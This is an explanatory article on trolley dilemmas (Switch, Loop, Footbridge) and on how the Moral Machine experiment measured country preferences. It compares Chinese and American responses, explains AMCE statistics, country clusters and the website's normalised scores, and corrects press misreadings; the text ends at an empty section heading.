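# Trolley dilemmas across cultures: what the Moral Machine and related studies show about China and the United States

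## What is a trolley dilemma, and what do its versions test?

A trolley dilemma is an imagined emergency in which a runaway rail vehicle is about to kill several people, usually five, and someone can save them only by doing something that will kill one other person. Philosophers wrote the classic versions between the 1960s and the 1980s to work out why killing one person to save several seems acceptable in some cases and monstrous in others. Psychologists later turned the stories into survey questions. The Moral Machine, a website built mainly to ask whom a self-driving car should spare, drew enough visitors for researchers to compare whole countries, and they often compare China and the United States. Respondents in the two countries mostly lean the same way but to different degrees, and the meaning of that difference depends a good deal on which question they were answering.

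### Three cases

The trolley dilemma began as a few lines in an essay about abortion, Philippa Foot's *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967). Foot described the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from one narrow track onto another. Five men are working on one track and one man on the other, and anyone on the track he enters will die. Foot thought it was clear that he should steer toward the one man. She compared this case with that of a judge who faces a mob holding five hostages and can save them only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. This also trades one life for five, but most people find it appalling. Foot wanted to know why we judge the two cases differently.

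In *The Trolley Problem*, Judith Jarvis Thomson (1985) gave the choice to a bystander instead of the driver. In her version, the driver has fainted, and a passer-by near a switch can turn the trolley away from five people and onto a side track, where it will kill one workman. A driver who does nothing kills the five by driving into them, whereas a bystander who does nothing only lets them die. Thomson thought it was still permissible for the bystander to turn the trolley. Psychologists now call this case Switch.

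In Footbridge, a bystander stands on a bridge over the track, next to a very heavy man who is leaning over the railing. There is no side track, and only a great weight in the trolley's path will stop it. Pushing the man off the bridge would stop the trolley and save the five people, but it would kill him. Everyone Thomson asked about this case told her that pushing him would be wrong.

The Loop version also uses a switch, but the side track now curves round and rejoins the main one. A diverted trolley would come back toward the five people if nothing stopped it, but it hits the one man on the side track and his body stops it.

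Surveys word the question differently, which matters when comparing their percentages. Thomson asked what a person *may* do, and noted that some people think morality requires turning the trolley while others think it only allows it. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, asked 70,000 people about all three cases under the heading "What should the man in blue do?" Someone who thinks diverting the trolley is allowed but optional can easily answer Thomson's question but has no obvious answer to this one.

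### Means, side effects and the trouble with Loop

Switch and Footbridge have the same death toll, so something else has to explain why people judge them differently. One old proposed explanation is the doctrine of double effect, which philosophers usually trace to Thomas Aquinas on killing in self-defence. As Foot stated it, a person may sometimes knowingly cause a harm that it would be wrong to intend, whether as a goal or as a means to one. The man on the side track dies as a side effect, since the five would be just as safe if he jumped clear, whereas the rescue in Footbridge needs the man's body to stop the trolley. Thomson's test for telling these cases apart is whether the rescue would still work if the one person vanished just before the agent acted. If it would, the agent is not using him.

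The doctrine excuses unintended harm only under further conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* lists several, including that the good result must be weighty enough to make up for the harm. Plausible versions also require the agent to keep the harm small and to look for less harmful alternatives. Foot gave the example of merchants who sell cooking oil they know is poisonous, and who are murderers even though they do not aim at anyone's death.

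Foot eventually rejected double effect as the explanation. She traced the verdicts to two duties, a strict one not to injure people and a weaker one to help them. Her tram driver will injure somebody whatever he does, so he should injure as few people as he can. The judge would have to injure someone to help others, and the duty to help is too weak to justify that. Thomson's bystander case undermines this explanation, because the bystander also injures one person to help five, and most people think he may do so.

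Loop is a problem for double effect. By the vanishing test, the man on the loop is a means, like the man on the bridge, because without his body the trolley would come round and kill the five. Yet the bystander throws the same switch as before, and Thomson could not believe that the extra track made a major moral difference. Frances Kamm tried to defend the intuition that the bystander may turn the trolley by distinguishing what an agent does *in order to* bring something about from what she does *because* it will come about. On this view, the bystander turns the trolley to get it away from the five and is willing to do so because the man's body will keep it from returning, but she does not aim at the collision. *The Loop Case and Kamm's Doctrine of Triple Effect* (2008) argues that this distinction, even if sound, does not seem to apply to Loop.

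Survey respondents also find Loop hard to judge. *Putting the Trolley in Order* (2011) reported that people's judgements about it vary with context. *Are Intuitions About Moral Relevance Susceptible to Framing Effects?* reports that people rate turning the trolley in Loop as less permissible when they have just read a pushing case than when they have just read Switch. Awad and colleagues showed their three cases in random order, which evens out the effect across a country but doesn't remove it from any one person's answers. They also note that many people find it hard to say whether the man's death in Loop is intended or only foreseen, and that acceptance of the act tends to fall between the levels for the other two cases.

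### Personal force

Footbridge also differs from Switch because the agent pushes somebody. In *Pushing Moral Buttons*, Greene, Cushman and colleagues (2009) called this factor personal force. They defined it as force that the agent's own muscles apply to the victim, through the hands or a rigid object such as a pole. Firing a gun does not count, because an explosion propels the bullet.

The team wrote four versions of Footbridge to separate the effect of muscular force from the effects of touch and distance, and gave each participant one version. The agent pushes the man by hand, pushes him with a pole, drops him through a trapdoor using a switch right beside him, or works the trapdoor from a distance. Neither touch nor distance significantly changed how acceptable people found the act. People rated pushing with the pole as less acceptable than using the nearby trapdoor switch, by about 0.4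 of a standard deviation, a moderate effect.

A second experiment varied personal force and harm as a means separately. In one story, the agent must run across a narrow footbridge to reach the switch and knocks a man to his death on the way. The agent uses personal force, but the death is a side effect, and participants found this about as acceptable as Loop. In another, he has to push the man aside deliberately to reach the switch, and participants found this less acceptable. So personal force seems to count against an act mainly when the agent harms someone as a means. It is less clear whether harming someone as a means matters without personal force. Participants rated Loop no lower than a variant in which a heavy weight behind the man stops the trolley, so that his death is a side effect. But when Greene and colleagues reanalysed 19 dilemmas from an earlier study, harm as a means drew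 lower ratings even without personal force, though the effect was weaker.

Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022), in *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, repeated the experiments in 45 countries. Personal force lowered acceptance in all three of their country groups: Eastern, Southern and Western. They could not establish whether force and intention reinforce each other in the Eastern group. The small Eastern sample may be part of the reason, since after strict exclusions 323 Eastern participants remained for the trolley version of that test, compared with 2,971 Western ones.

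Loop is odd but useful in a survey because it separates two features that change together between Switch and Footbridge. In Loop, as in Footbridge, the death is a means of saving the others, but nobody is pushed. If acceptance in some country drops sharply only between Loop and Footbridge, people there are probably reacting to the pushing, though physical force may not be the full explanation. Thomson's explanation was that toppling a man off a bridge wrongs him even if he lands unhurt, whereas turning a trolley toward him does him no wrong if it happens to miss.

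### What the labels mean

Psychologists usually call accepting the sacrifice a "utilitarian" answer and refusing it a "deontological" one, terms taken from moral philosophy. Utilitarianism is the theory that we should always bring about the greatest total welfare, counting everyone's equally. Deontological theories hold that some acts are wrong because of the kind of act they are, for instance because they violate a right, even when they would do more good than harm.

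The labels "utilitarian" and "deontological" are convenient shorthand, but they are a poor guide to what someone believes. Thomson, for example, held that rights trump utilities, which no utilitarian accepts, yet a psychologist in 1985 would have scored her as utilitarian on Switch. (She later changed her mind and argued that the bystander should leave the switch alone.) Bago and colleagues say that they use the terms as labels for responses, and that some deontological rules would permit the killing.

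Kahane (2015), in *Sidetracked by trolleys*, argues that everyday morality already counts saving more lives as better than saving fewer, and in an emergency lets that consideration override a rule. Unlike utilitarianism, it does not demand the greatest possible good, and it allows people to put their own families first. Somebody who diverts the trolley may therefore be weighing two ordinary moral reasons without relying on utilitarian theory. Kahane also points out that philosophers introduced the cases as a puzzle within deontological ethics, on the assumption that utilitarianism is false.

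People can give the same answer to a trolley dilemma for different reasons. Gawronski and Ng (2024), in *Beyond Trolleyology*, observe that a person may accept the sacrifice because she cares a lot about the five or because she cares little about harming the one. People with strong psychopathic traits accept it more often than others do, and unusual concern for the general welfare is unlikely to be the reason. Refusing also nearly always means doing nothing. Gawronski and Ng imagine a reversed Footbridge case, in which the man is already about to fall into the trolley's path and the bystander could grab his arm, saving him and dooming the five. Someone who follows a moral norm of protecting the man would refuse to push him in the original case and would catch him in this one, while someone who dislikes intervening would do nothing in either. The usual cases cannot distinguish these motives,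 so a finding that Chinese respondents refuse more often than Americans could reflect a stronger norm against killing, less weight on the number of lives, or a reluctance to interfere.

### Killing one person, or choosing whom to save

Switch, Loop and Footbridge are sacrificial dilemmas, in which people judge whether it is permissible to cause one person's death to save several others. In a priority choice, somebody will die in any case, and people judge who should live.

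Foot's essay gives an example of each. In the first, a doctor is about to give one patient the whole supply of a scarce drug when five others arrive, each of whom needs only a fifth of it. Foot says that we let the five have it, with regret. In the second, the doctor can save a group of patients only by killing someone and making a serum from his body. Foot says that we refuse. The two answers are consistent, because the doctor is sharing out help in the first case and would have to injure someone to provide it in the second. A person can therefore be very reluctant to sacrifice someone and still favour the larger group whenever the only question is whom to help.

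The Moral Machine's questions about self-driving cars are priority choices, since one group or the other will die and the visitor picks which. They resemble Foot's original tram more than Thomson's bystander. The distinction between priority choices and sacrificial dilemmas isn't perfectly sharp. A car that swerves to spare five people kills someone who would otherwise have been safe, and a respondent who hates to intervene may hesitate, much as in Switch. In some sacrificial dilemmas the victim will die anyway, which makes them more like priority choices, and *Moral judgment reloaded* found participants more willing to do the harm in those. Even so, a country's reluctance to push a man off a bridge is weak evidence about whether its people would spare the larger group in front of a car, so researchers have to ask about that separately.

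### Why researchers took the cases abroad

Most of the early evidence came from Western, educated, rich societies; Greene and colleagues recruited the participants for their first experiment in public places in New York and Boston. A pattern found there might reflect how human minds work in general, or only local upbringing. Awad and colleagues argue that the more varied the countries in which a pattern holds, the stronger the case for a common mental process. They add that where answers differ, comparing many countries makes it easier to find the cultural trait responsible, because any two countries differ in a great many traits. Researchers often compared the United States with China or Japan, it seems partly because psychologists so often contrast a collectivist East Asia with an individualist West. Bago and colleagues, for instance, expected people in collectivist cultures to accept sacrifice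 less, citing research that links such cultures to greater empathic concern. Researchers also had an early result to follow up. In a survey with large random samples, Ahlenius and Tännsjö had found Chinese participants less willing than Americans or Russians to sacrifice the one in all three cases. Only data from more countries revealed that comparing just China and the United States makes East and West look further apart than they are. Americans are among the Westerners most willing to sacrifice the one, and Chinese people are among the Easterners least willing.

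## How did the Moral Machine measure a country's preferences?

The Moral Machine is the main source of data on priority choices from many countries. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions that about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories had made on the site. Because different users saw different crashes, the team reduced each country's answers to nine numbers rather than comparing the decisions directly. It then rescaled those numbers one way to sort the countries into groups and another way for a public website.

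The site went online on 23 June 2016 as a companion to a paper about self-driving cars, and crashed thirty minutes later. Awad and Dsouza recall in *Inside the Moral Machine* that they modelled it on personality quizzes and designed it to encourage sharing. It reached the front page of Reddit twice, YouTubers filmed themselves struggling with the choices, and it became very popular on Japanese Twitter. Between November 2016 and March 2017, the team added nine languages, including Chinese, to the original English. The published data end on 20 December 2017.

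### Thirteen crashes

A visitor to the site's main mode sees a self-driving car whose brakes have failed and two pictures of what it could do next. Each picture shows who would die. The question is "What should the self-driving car do?", and the visitor answers by clicking on one of the pictures. (Another mode shows Switch, Loop and Footbridge, but the 2018 paper leaves those answers out.)

In Awad and colleagues' printed example, if the car stays on course, it kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it kills its passengers, who are a man, a woman and a boy.

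A session consists of 13 such crashes, with one to five characters on each side. The characters come from a set of 20 that includes children, elderly people, doctors, executives, athletes, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. Two crashes test each of six dimensions: species, gender, age, fitness, social status and number of characters. The thirteenth uses a random mix of characters.

For every dimension except number, the two sides are the same size, and the software chooses characters in pairs, one for each side. In a gender crash, a female doctor on one side faces a male doctor on the other. In an age crash, each younger character faces an older one of the same sex, and the pair can be a child and an adult, an adult and an elderly person, or a child and an elderly person. The three passengers and three elderly pedestrians fit this pattern. "Sparing the young" in the results therefore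 means sparing the younger side, which may consist of adults. Fitness crashes pair large people, ordinary adults and athletes in the same way. Status crashes originally covered a wide range of characters, but for the published result the team narrowed the comparison to homeless people and executives.

The software builds the number crashes differently. It first puts the same one to four characters on both sides, then adds at least one more to one side, for a total of up to five on that side. A user might have to choose between a doctor and a boy on one side and a doctor, a boy and two women on the other. Every character in the smaller group is matched by one in the larger group, so a user has no reason to prefer the smaller group because of who is in it. The extra characters can be any in the cast, including animals, so the larger group is sometimes the same people plus a cat.

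The software also varies three features in every crash:

- **Swerving.** One group dies if the car stays on course and the other dies if it swerves, and chance decides which is which.
- **Passengers or pedestrians.** The crash sets people in the car against people on the crossing, or two groups of pedestrians against each other.
- **Legal crossing.** There may be no signals at all, or pedestrians may be crossing on green or on red. If two groups of pedestrians face each other and there are signals, one group has green and the other red.

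These features multiply the number of possible crashes by 18, to about 26 million, not counting the random mixtures. At the end of a session, users see a summary comparing their choices with everyone else's and can fill in a survey. The site infers each user's country from their IP address.

### The average marginal component effect

A single click is hard to interpret. Someone who keeps the car on course in the printed example may want to save the younger group or protect the passengers, may hold jaywalking against the pedestrians, or may dislike swerving. In other crashes, the older group is crossing legally, or the car must swerve to save the younger one. Because these combinations are random, the other influences average out over many crashes, and researchers can isolate the effect of age.

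Survey researchers call this kind of design a conjoint experiment, and their usual measure is the average marginal component effect, or AMCE. Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments*, define it as the average change in the probability that people choose an option when one attribute changes and the others stay fixed, averaged over all the values those others can take. For age in the Moral Machine it comes to:

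AMCE = average over all *a* of [ P(spared | younger, *a*) − P(spared | older, *a*) ]

Here *a* stands for one combination of everything else in the crash, such as "pedestrians, crossing on red, car must swerve to spare them". When assignment is fully random, researchers can subtract the share of older groups that users spared from the share of younger groups that they spared, without matching up the combinations one by one. A simple linear regression gives the same number.

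The global AMCE for age was 0.49, which doesn't mean that 49% of users spared the young. In an age crash the younger side always faces an older one, and the user must spare exactly one of them. If users spare the younger side with probability *p*, they spare the older side with probability 1 − *p*. So:

*p* − (1 − *p*) = 0.49, and therefore *p* = 0.745

Users spared the younger side about three times in four. The same conversion, *p* = (1 + AMCE) / 2, works for the other eight attributes, because the team estimated each one from crashes in which each side had one of the two alternatives. Survey researchers also report *p*, which they call the marginal mean. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) does so in an experiment on how people want governments to regulate AI.

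The estimate assumes that a user's answer doesn't depend on which crashes came earlier or which picture was on the left, and that the software assigned the attributes at random. Awad and colleagues tested whether earlier crashes mattered by calculating the effects separately for each crash in a session, from the first to the thirteenth. They made a similar comparison for left and right. The effects differed a little but never changed direction. The team also repeated the analysis with only each user's first complete session, since people who had seen their summary might start answering differently. The order of the nine effects stayed the same.

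The team had to adjust for limits in the random assignment. Passengers can't jaywalk, so the software never combined "passenger" with "crossing on red", and comparing all passengers with all pedestrians would mix in the effect of the law. For that comparison, the team used only crashes without crossing signals. To measure the effect of the law, it used only crashes between pedestrians on green and pedestrians on red. Crashes without signals also came up more often, so the team weighted the data to correct for this.

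### What the average leaves out

An AMCE is an average over both people and crashes. A value of about 0.5 could mean that every user spares the younger side three times in four, or that half of the users always spare it and the other half spare each side equally often. Similarly, a country's AMCE could be low because its people disagree or because individuals choose inconsistently.

Averaging over crashes can hide just as much. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019) reports that in Moral Machine crashes between younger and older female characters, users spared the younger side in 87% to 94% of cases when it was crossing legally, but in only 53% to 72% when it was crossing illegally. An attribute with an AMCE near zero may still matter a good deal if it pushes choices one way in some crashes and the opposite way in others. *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses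 in Conjoint Analysis* (2022) warns against reading a small AMCE as proof that an attribute has little influence.

The size of an effect also depends on which groups the designers set against each other. The team later added some crashes between similar groups, such as young against young, and left them out of the main results. In a crash like this, one young group survives and one dies whichever option the user chooses. Awad and colleagues expected that including these crashes at equal weight would halve the effects of age, gender, fitness, status and species. The age effect would drop to about 0.25 even if users' preferences stayed the same. Countries whose people played the same game can still be compared, but an AMCE from the Moral Machine is hard to compare with one from a differently designed survey.

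### The nine global effects

The table lists the nine preferences from strongest to weakest in the pooled data. The middle column gives the approximate range of individual countries' AMCEs, based on the scatter plots in the paper's supplement. The last column converts that range into shares of choices.

| Preference | Country AMCEs, roughly | Share choosing the favoured side |
|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.3 to 0.7 | 65% to 85% |
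| More characters over fewer | 0.4 to 0.6 | 70% to 80% |
| Younger over older | 0.4 to 0.6 | 70% to 80% |
| Legal over illegal crossing | 0.25 to 0.45 | 63% to 73% |
| Higher over lower status | 0.2 to 0.5 | 60% to 75% |
| Fitter over less fit | 0.05 to 0.25 | 53% to 63% |
| Female over male | 0 to 0.3 | 50% to 65% |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0 to 0.2 | 50% to 60% |
| Staying on course over swerving | 0 to 0.09 | 50% to 55% |

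Awad and colleagues single out the three strongest preferences as possible building blocks for machine ethics. The preference for sparing more characters grew with the difference in number between the two groups, and a difference of two had about the average effect. Social status mattered more than one might expect. Inside Science rounded the gap between executives and homeless people to 40 percentage points, and the gap between fit and overweight people to 20. The weakest preference was for staying on course, with a pooled AMCE of 0.06, which means that users preferred it in 53% of crashes. The pooled answers therefore show only a slight reluctance to intervene, although that motive makes refusals in Switch and Footbridge hard to interpret.

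Because the crashes were random, the team could also compare individual characters. It looked at cases with a single character on one side and measured how users' choices changed when that character replaced an ordinary adult. Users were 15 percentage points more likely to spare a girl than an ordinary adult, and 16 points less likely to spare a cat. They were most likely to spare a baby in a stroller, and slightly less likely to spare a criminal than a dog.

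The pooled effects give more weight to countries with many participants, such as the United States, Russia and Germany. Sampling error is tiny at this scale (the standard error for age is 0.0008), but that doesn't show whether the participants resembled their compatriots.

### Three clusters of countries

To compare countries, the team kept those with at least 100 respondents. This left 130, with samples ranging from 101 people to 448,125, and the team calculated all nine AMCEs for each. It then standardised them, replacing each AMCE with a z-score:

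*z* = (country's AMCE − average of all countries) / standard deviation across countries

A *z* of 1 means the country is one standard deviation above the average country on that attribute. Without this standardization, the preference for humans over pets, which varies a lot between countries, would have dominated the comparison, and the preference for staying on course would hardly have counted.

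Each country's nine z-scores define a point in nine-dimensional space, and a clustering algorithm groups countries whose points lie close together. It starts with each country as its own group. At each step it merges the two groups whose union adds least to the variation within groups (Ward's method), until all the countries are joined in one tree. The tree had three main branches, which the team named Western, Eastern and Southern.

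The team named the three clusters after calculating them, and the names fit loosely. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, but also Kenya and South Africa, as Quartz points out in *The East and West have very different ideas on who to save*. The Eastern cluster contains China, Japan and Taiwan, along with Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster contains most of Latin America, along with France and several territories with French ties. When the team divided the same tree into nine smaller groups, China was grouped with Japan, South Korea, Cambodia and Saudi Arabia, and the United States with Britain, Canada, South Africa and Vietnam.

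Awad and colleagues compared these nine groups with the nine cultural regions of the Inglehart–Welzel map, which sorts countries by their answers to surveys of values. About 59% of the countries belonged to the most common region in their group, well above what random groupings produced. The three large clusters also stayed almost the same when the team used only answers from people who had looked at the pictures without opening the written descriptions, so differences in translation probably did not create them. The answers clearly follow some cultural pattern, but about two in five countries fell outside their group's main region, which makes membership of the Eastern cluster a poor stand-in for East Asian culture.

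The paper charts the clusters on a wheel with nine spokes, one for each attribute, using average z-scores. The differences look large partly because standardising gives every attribute the same spread, however small the underlying differences. Countries vary by about 0.4 in their preference for humans over pets and by only about 0.09 in their preference for staying on course, yet the two ranges take up similar lengths on a standardised scale. Western countries stand out for preferring inaction, but even in a country near the top of that range, at 0.09, people would keep the car on course in only about 55% of crashes. A negative z-score means only that a country is below average. On age, for example, people in a country far below average can still spare the younger side most of the time.

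### The scores on the public website

The team also built a public Moral Machine results page, where anyone can click on a country, or on two to compare them, and see how they differ from the world average on the nine attributes. This page ranks 117 countries and uses a different scale. Ng and Kasneci (2026), in *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, checked its formula against the open data:

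score = (country's AMCE − lowest AMCE) / (highest AMCE − lowest AMCE)

On the normalised score, the country with the weakest preference gets 0, the one with the strongest gets 1, and the rest fall in between in proportion to their AMCEs.

Japan, for instance, scores 0 for sparing more characters because its AMCE is the lowest of the 117 countries. That AMCE is still about 0.4, which means Japanese users spared the larger group in roughly 70% of cases. Users in the country that scores 1 did so in roughly 80%. The whole scale therefore covers about ten percentage points of actual choices, and two countries half the scale apart differ by about five. On status, where countries vary more, half the scale corresponds to seven or eight points.

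Scores for different attributes are not comparable because each attribute has its own minimum and maximum. A country that scores 0.8 for status and 0.3 for age may well care more about age. The two countries at the ends also set the scale, so one unusual country can push all the other scores closer together. Small samples produce extreme values more often, so an end point may rest on an unreliable estimate. A score of 0.5 is the midpoint between the two extremes. Ng and Kasneci describe it as the median preference, but more than half of the countries may lie on one side of it.

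The press has misread low scores as reversed preferences. The South China Morning Post, in *Chinese prefer killing pedestrians over passengers when autonomous cars fail*, reported that Chinese and Japanese respondents were likely to spare the old over the young. In fact, they favoured the young, but less strongly than respondents elsewhere. As Ng and Kasneci note, all the countries in the ranking leaned towards sparing younger people, larger groups and people of higher status.

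## How far apart were Chinese and American answers in the Moral Machine?

Chinese visitors to the Moral Machine spared the younger group in about 67% of crashes that set younger people against older ones, and American visitors did so in about 74%. When a larger group faced a smaller one, Chinese visitors spared the larger group about 71% of the time and Americans about 76%. The two countries barely differed on social status. All of these gaps look much larger in the website's normalised scores, where the United States gets 0.63 for sparing the young and China gets 0.10.

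### From scores back to choices

Ng and Kasneci list the website's scores for both countries on three attributes. The United States has 0.68 for sparing more characters, 0.63 for sparing the young and 0.52 for sparing people of higher status. China has 0.21, 0.10 and 0.43. To turn a score back into an AMCE, we need the AMCEs of the countries at the two ends of the scale:

AMCE = lowest + score × (highest − lowest)

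For number of characters, the lowest AMCE is Japan's, at 0.374, and the highest is about 0.6, judging by the scatter plots in Awad and colleagues' supplement. That makes the American AMCE 0.374 + 0.68 × 0.226, or about 0.53, and the Chinese one about 0.42. Adding 1 to an AMCE and halving the result gives the share of choices that favoured the larger group, which was 76% in the United States, 71% in China and 69% in Japan. The highest AMCE could be as much as 0.64, which would make the gap between China and the United States six percentage points instead of five.

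Age takes more work. The highest AMCE on the website's scale is 0.585, but we have to work out the lowest. Ng and Kasneci found that the website's age scores only make sense if it leaves out two small territories with very strong preferences for the young, Guernsey (0.642) and Réunion (0.598). Putting them back stretches the scale and lowers the scores of the four countries in their study by up to 0.12. Stretching lowers high scores the most, so the drop of 0.12 must be Mexico's, from 0.68 to 0.56. Mexico's AMCE is the same on either scale:

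lowest + 0.68 × (0.585 − lowest) = lowest + 0.56 × (0.642 − lowest)

The lowest AMCE is therefore about 0.32, somewhat below the roughly 0.4 it appears to be at a glance on the scatter plots. On this scale, the AMCE for age is 0.49 for the United States, the same as the worldwide figure, and 0.35 for China.

Guernsey also shows why a score of 0.50 isn't necessarily the score of the median country. Including the two territories would lower the American age score from 0.63 to about 0.52, even though nobody's answers had changed and the median of 117 countries would hardly move.

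For status, both ends of the scale come from the scatter plots, at roughly 0.2 and 0.5. Each country's level could therefore be off by a few points, but the gap between the two countries is small wherever the exact ends are.

The table gives AMCEs, with shares of choices in brackets. Where it shows a range, the range is rough and covers all countries, and the last column gives the largest gap possible within it. Quartz reported the Chinese ranks, which are out of 117.

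| Preference | United States | China | Gap in share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| More characters over fewer | 0.53 (76%) | 0.42 (71%) | 5 points |
| Younger over older | 0.49 (74%) | 0.35 (67%) | 7 points |
| Higher over lower status | 0.36 (68%) | 0.33 (66%) | 1 or 2 points |
| Legal over illegal crossing | 0.25 to 0.45 | high in the same range (9th) | at most 10 points |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0 to 0.2 | near 0 (116th) | at most 10 points |
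| Humans over pets | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.3 to 0.7 | at most 20 points |
| Female over male | 0 to 0.3 | 0 to 0.3 | at most 15 points |
| Fitter over less fit | 0.05 to 0.25 | 0.05 to 0.25 | at most 10 points |
| Staying on course over swerving | 0 to 0.09 | 0 to 0.09 | at most 5 points |

The real gaps in the last four rows are probably well short of these limits. On pets, women and fitness, the Southern cluster's averages are the ones that stand out. But a country can differ widely from its cluster's average. Awad and colleagues found that all three clusters favoured pedestrians to about the same extent, even though the Eastern cluster includes both Japan, which ranks first on that attribute, and China, which ranks 116th.

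### Weaker preferences, but not across the board

Chinese visitors' preferences were not uniformly weaker than American visitors', so careless clicking alone is unlikely to explain the differences. Random clicking pulls every AMCE towards zero by the same proportion, but the Chinese AMCE is about 70% of the American one for age, 80% for number and 90% for status. Only eight countries favoured legal crossing more strongly than China did, which would also be unlikely if many Chinese visitors had clicked at random. Some random clicking may still have contributed.

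Chinese visitors probably cared more about legal crossing than Americans did, and this could itself have lowered the age effect a little. Someone who always spares whoever is crossing on green will spare the elderly when they have the green light, even if he or she otherwise strongly favours the young. If such conflicts mattered a great deal, countries that favour legal crossing strongly should tend to favour the young weakly. This tendency exists but is slight, with a correlation of −0.11 across the 130 countries. The correlation between favouring legal crossing and favouring the larger group is −0.24.

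The preferences for the young and for the larger group, however, are closely correlated (0.65), so a country that is low on one is usually low on the other. China's low positions on both are therefore not fully separate findings, and whatever explains one may well explain much of the other.

### Chinese visitors did not prefer to save the old

The South China Morning Post misread China's low score on age as a preference for saving the old. Quartz made a similar mistake about the whole Eastern cluster, in the same article that correctly gave China's rank as 115th. A preference for saving the old would make the AMCE for age negative. China's is about 0.35, which means Chinese visitors spared the younger side about twice as often as the older one. Visitors in Japan spared the younger side about 70% of the time.

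Ng and Kasneci found no reversal on age, number or status in any of the 130 countries, including the 13 that the website leaves out. Gender is a slight exception, since Awad and colleagues say only that people in "nearly all countries" favoured female characters.

The mistake probably comes from the Moral Machine results page, where a grey area marks the world average. A country below that average on "Sparing the Younger" can seem to favour the old, even if most of its choices favour the young. The World Economic Forum (2018) avoided the error by writing that people in southern countries had a "relatively stronger tendency" to spare the young, especially compared with the Eastern cluster.

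### Did Chinese visitors favour passengers over pedestrians?

The South China Morning Post's headline was that Chinese people "prefer killing pedestrians over passengers". This claim is closer to the data than the one about age, because the worldwide preference for sparing pedestrians is weak and China ranks next to last. In the scatter plots, countries' AMCEs for this preference range from about 0 to about 0.2. China's is near the bottom of that range, which means that Chinese visitors spared the people in the car almost as often as the people on the crossing.

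The plots are too coarse to show whether China falls just above zero or just below it. If its AMCE were −0.05, Chinese visitors would have spared the passengers in 52.5% of these crashes, only a slight preference for passengers. The ranking does show that visitors from almost every other country spared pedestrians more often than Chinese visitors did. Even in Japan, which ranks first, visitors spared the pedestrians only about 60% of the time.

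Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*, pooled the human answers from all the Eastern countries and found a positive AMCE on all nine attributes, including this one. But they weighted each country by its number of responses, so countries where the site was popular, such as Japan, count for more. China's AMCE for this attribute could therefore be slightly negative even though the Eastern average is positive.

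The American figure for pedestrians is also uncertain. Awad and colleagues reweighted answers from the American visitors who had filled in the survey, so that the sample matched the US population in age, gender, income and education. The other eight effects kept their direction and order, but the effect for pedestrians did not. Chinese visitors probably favoured pedestrians less than Americans did, but the size of that gap is among the least certain figures in the comparison.

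### China, its neighbours and the West

The ranks make China and the United States look like opposites. On sparing more characters the United States is 14th and China 113th, with 98 countries between them. All 98 fit into a band about five percentage points wide. The scores that Ng and Kasneci give for Japan and Mexico, converted in the same way, are just as close together:

| Share of choices favouring | United States | Mexico | Japan | China |
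|---|---|---|---|---|
| the larger group | 76% | 75% | 69% | 71% |
| the younger side | 74% | 75% | 70% | 67% |
| people of higher status | 68% | 69% | 66% | 66% |

Japan and China have similar shares here, but Japanese visitors favoured the larger group less than Chinese visitors did and favoured the young more. South Korea ranks 110th on age, between Japan (103rd) and China (115th), and India is not far above them at 99th. Canada, Britain and South Africa rank 29th, 34th and 38th. East Asian and English-speaking countries therefore differ fairly consistently on age, and China ranks lowest of the countries listed here.

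Awad and colleagues calculated how far each country's answers were from American answers across all nine attributes combined. In their chart, Canada, Australia and Britain are closest to the United States. China is among the dozen or so countries farthest away, and Japan is farther still. Taiwan, South Korea and Hong Kong are also far away, though somewhat nearer than China. But the distances don't consistently separate Eastern countries from Western ones. Singapore and Vietnam are nearer than Norway or Switzerland, and Brazil is almost as far away as China.

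These distances reach about 6, far more than raw AMCEs could produce, so the team must have used standardised values, as it did for the clusters. The distances don't show the direction of a difference. China and Japan are both far from the United States, but they are at opposite ends of the ranking for sparing pedestrians.

### How much do individual answers overlap?

If a single answer to an age crash is equally likely to come from China or the United States, the best way to guess its origin is to say "American" if the visitor spared the younger side and "Chinese" otherwise. You would be right about 53 or 54 times in 100, compared with 50 for a coin toss. In a sample with equal numbers of answers from the two countries, nationality would account for less than 1% of the variation in these choices.

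Some of the remaining variation comes from differences between the crashes rather than disagreement between people, and two age crashes per session are too few to show how strongly any one visitor favours the young. The country averages therefore show that Chinese and American *answers* overlap heavily, but not how many Chinese visitors held a view that would be unusual in the United States.

Differences within countries give some sense of scale. Nearly half a million visitors gave their age, gender, education, income, politics and religious views. When Awad and colleagues divided them by each of these traits, both groups leaned the same way on all nine attributes. No trait changed the probability of a favoured choice by as much as ten percentage points. (For traits measured on a scale, such as income, this means the effect of a one-standard-deviation difference.) A gap of five to seven points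 between two countries is therefore not trivial by the standards of this data, but not exceptional either.

Kim and colleagues compared groups more directly, by treating each group's nine AMCEs as a point and measuring the distance between points. Older and younger respondents were farther apart than Eastern and Western ones, and so were men and women. This may be partly because of how they drew the groups. The younger respondents were 18 to 21 and the older ones 32 or over, which leaves out everyone aged 22 to 31. Pooling the Eastern countries also combines China with Japan, which cancels out some of what is distinctive about each. China on its own could well be farther from the United States than the pooled East is from the West.

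## Do Chinese and American respondents rank the classic trolley cases the same way?

As far as anyone has measured, more people in both countries accept the sacrifice in Switch than in Loop, and more accept it in Loop than in Footbridge. Chinese respondents usually accept it less often than Westerners do. In Switch, Chinese and German visitors to the Moral Machine website differed by 24 percentage points, whereas Chinese and American visitors differed by only five to seven points on sparing the larger group or the young. The same order has held in nearly every other country where researchers have looked for it, although it was hard to detect in one Nicaraguan village.

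### A random sample in three countries

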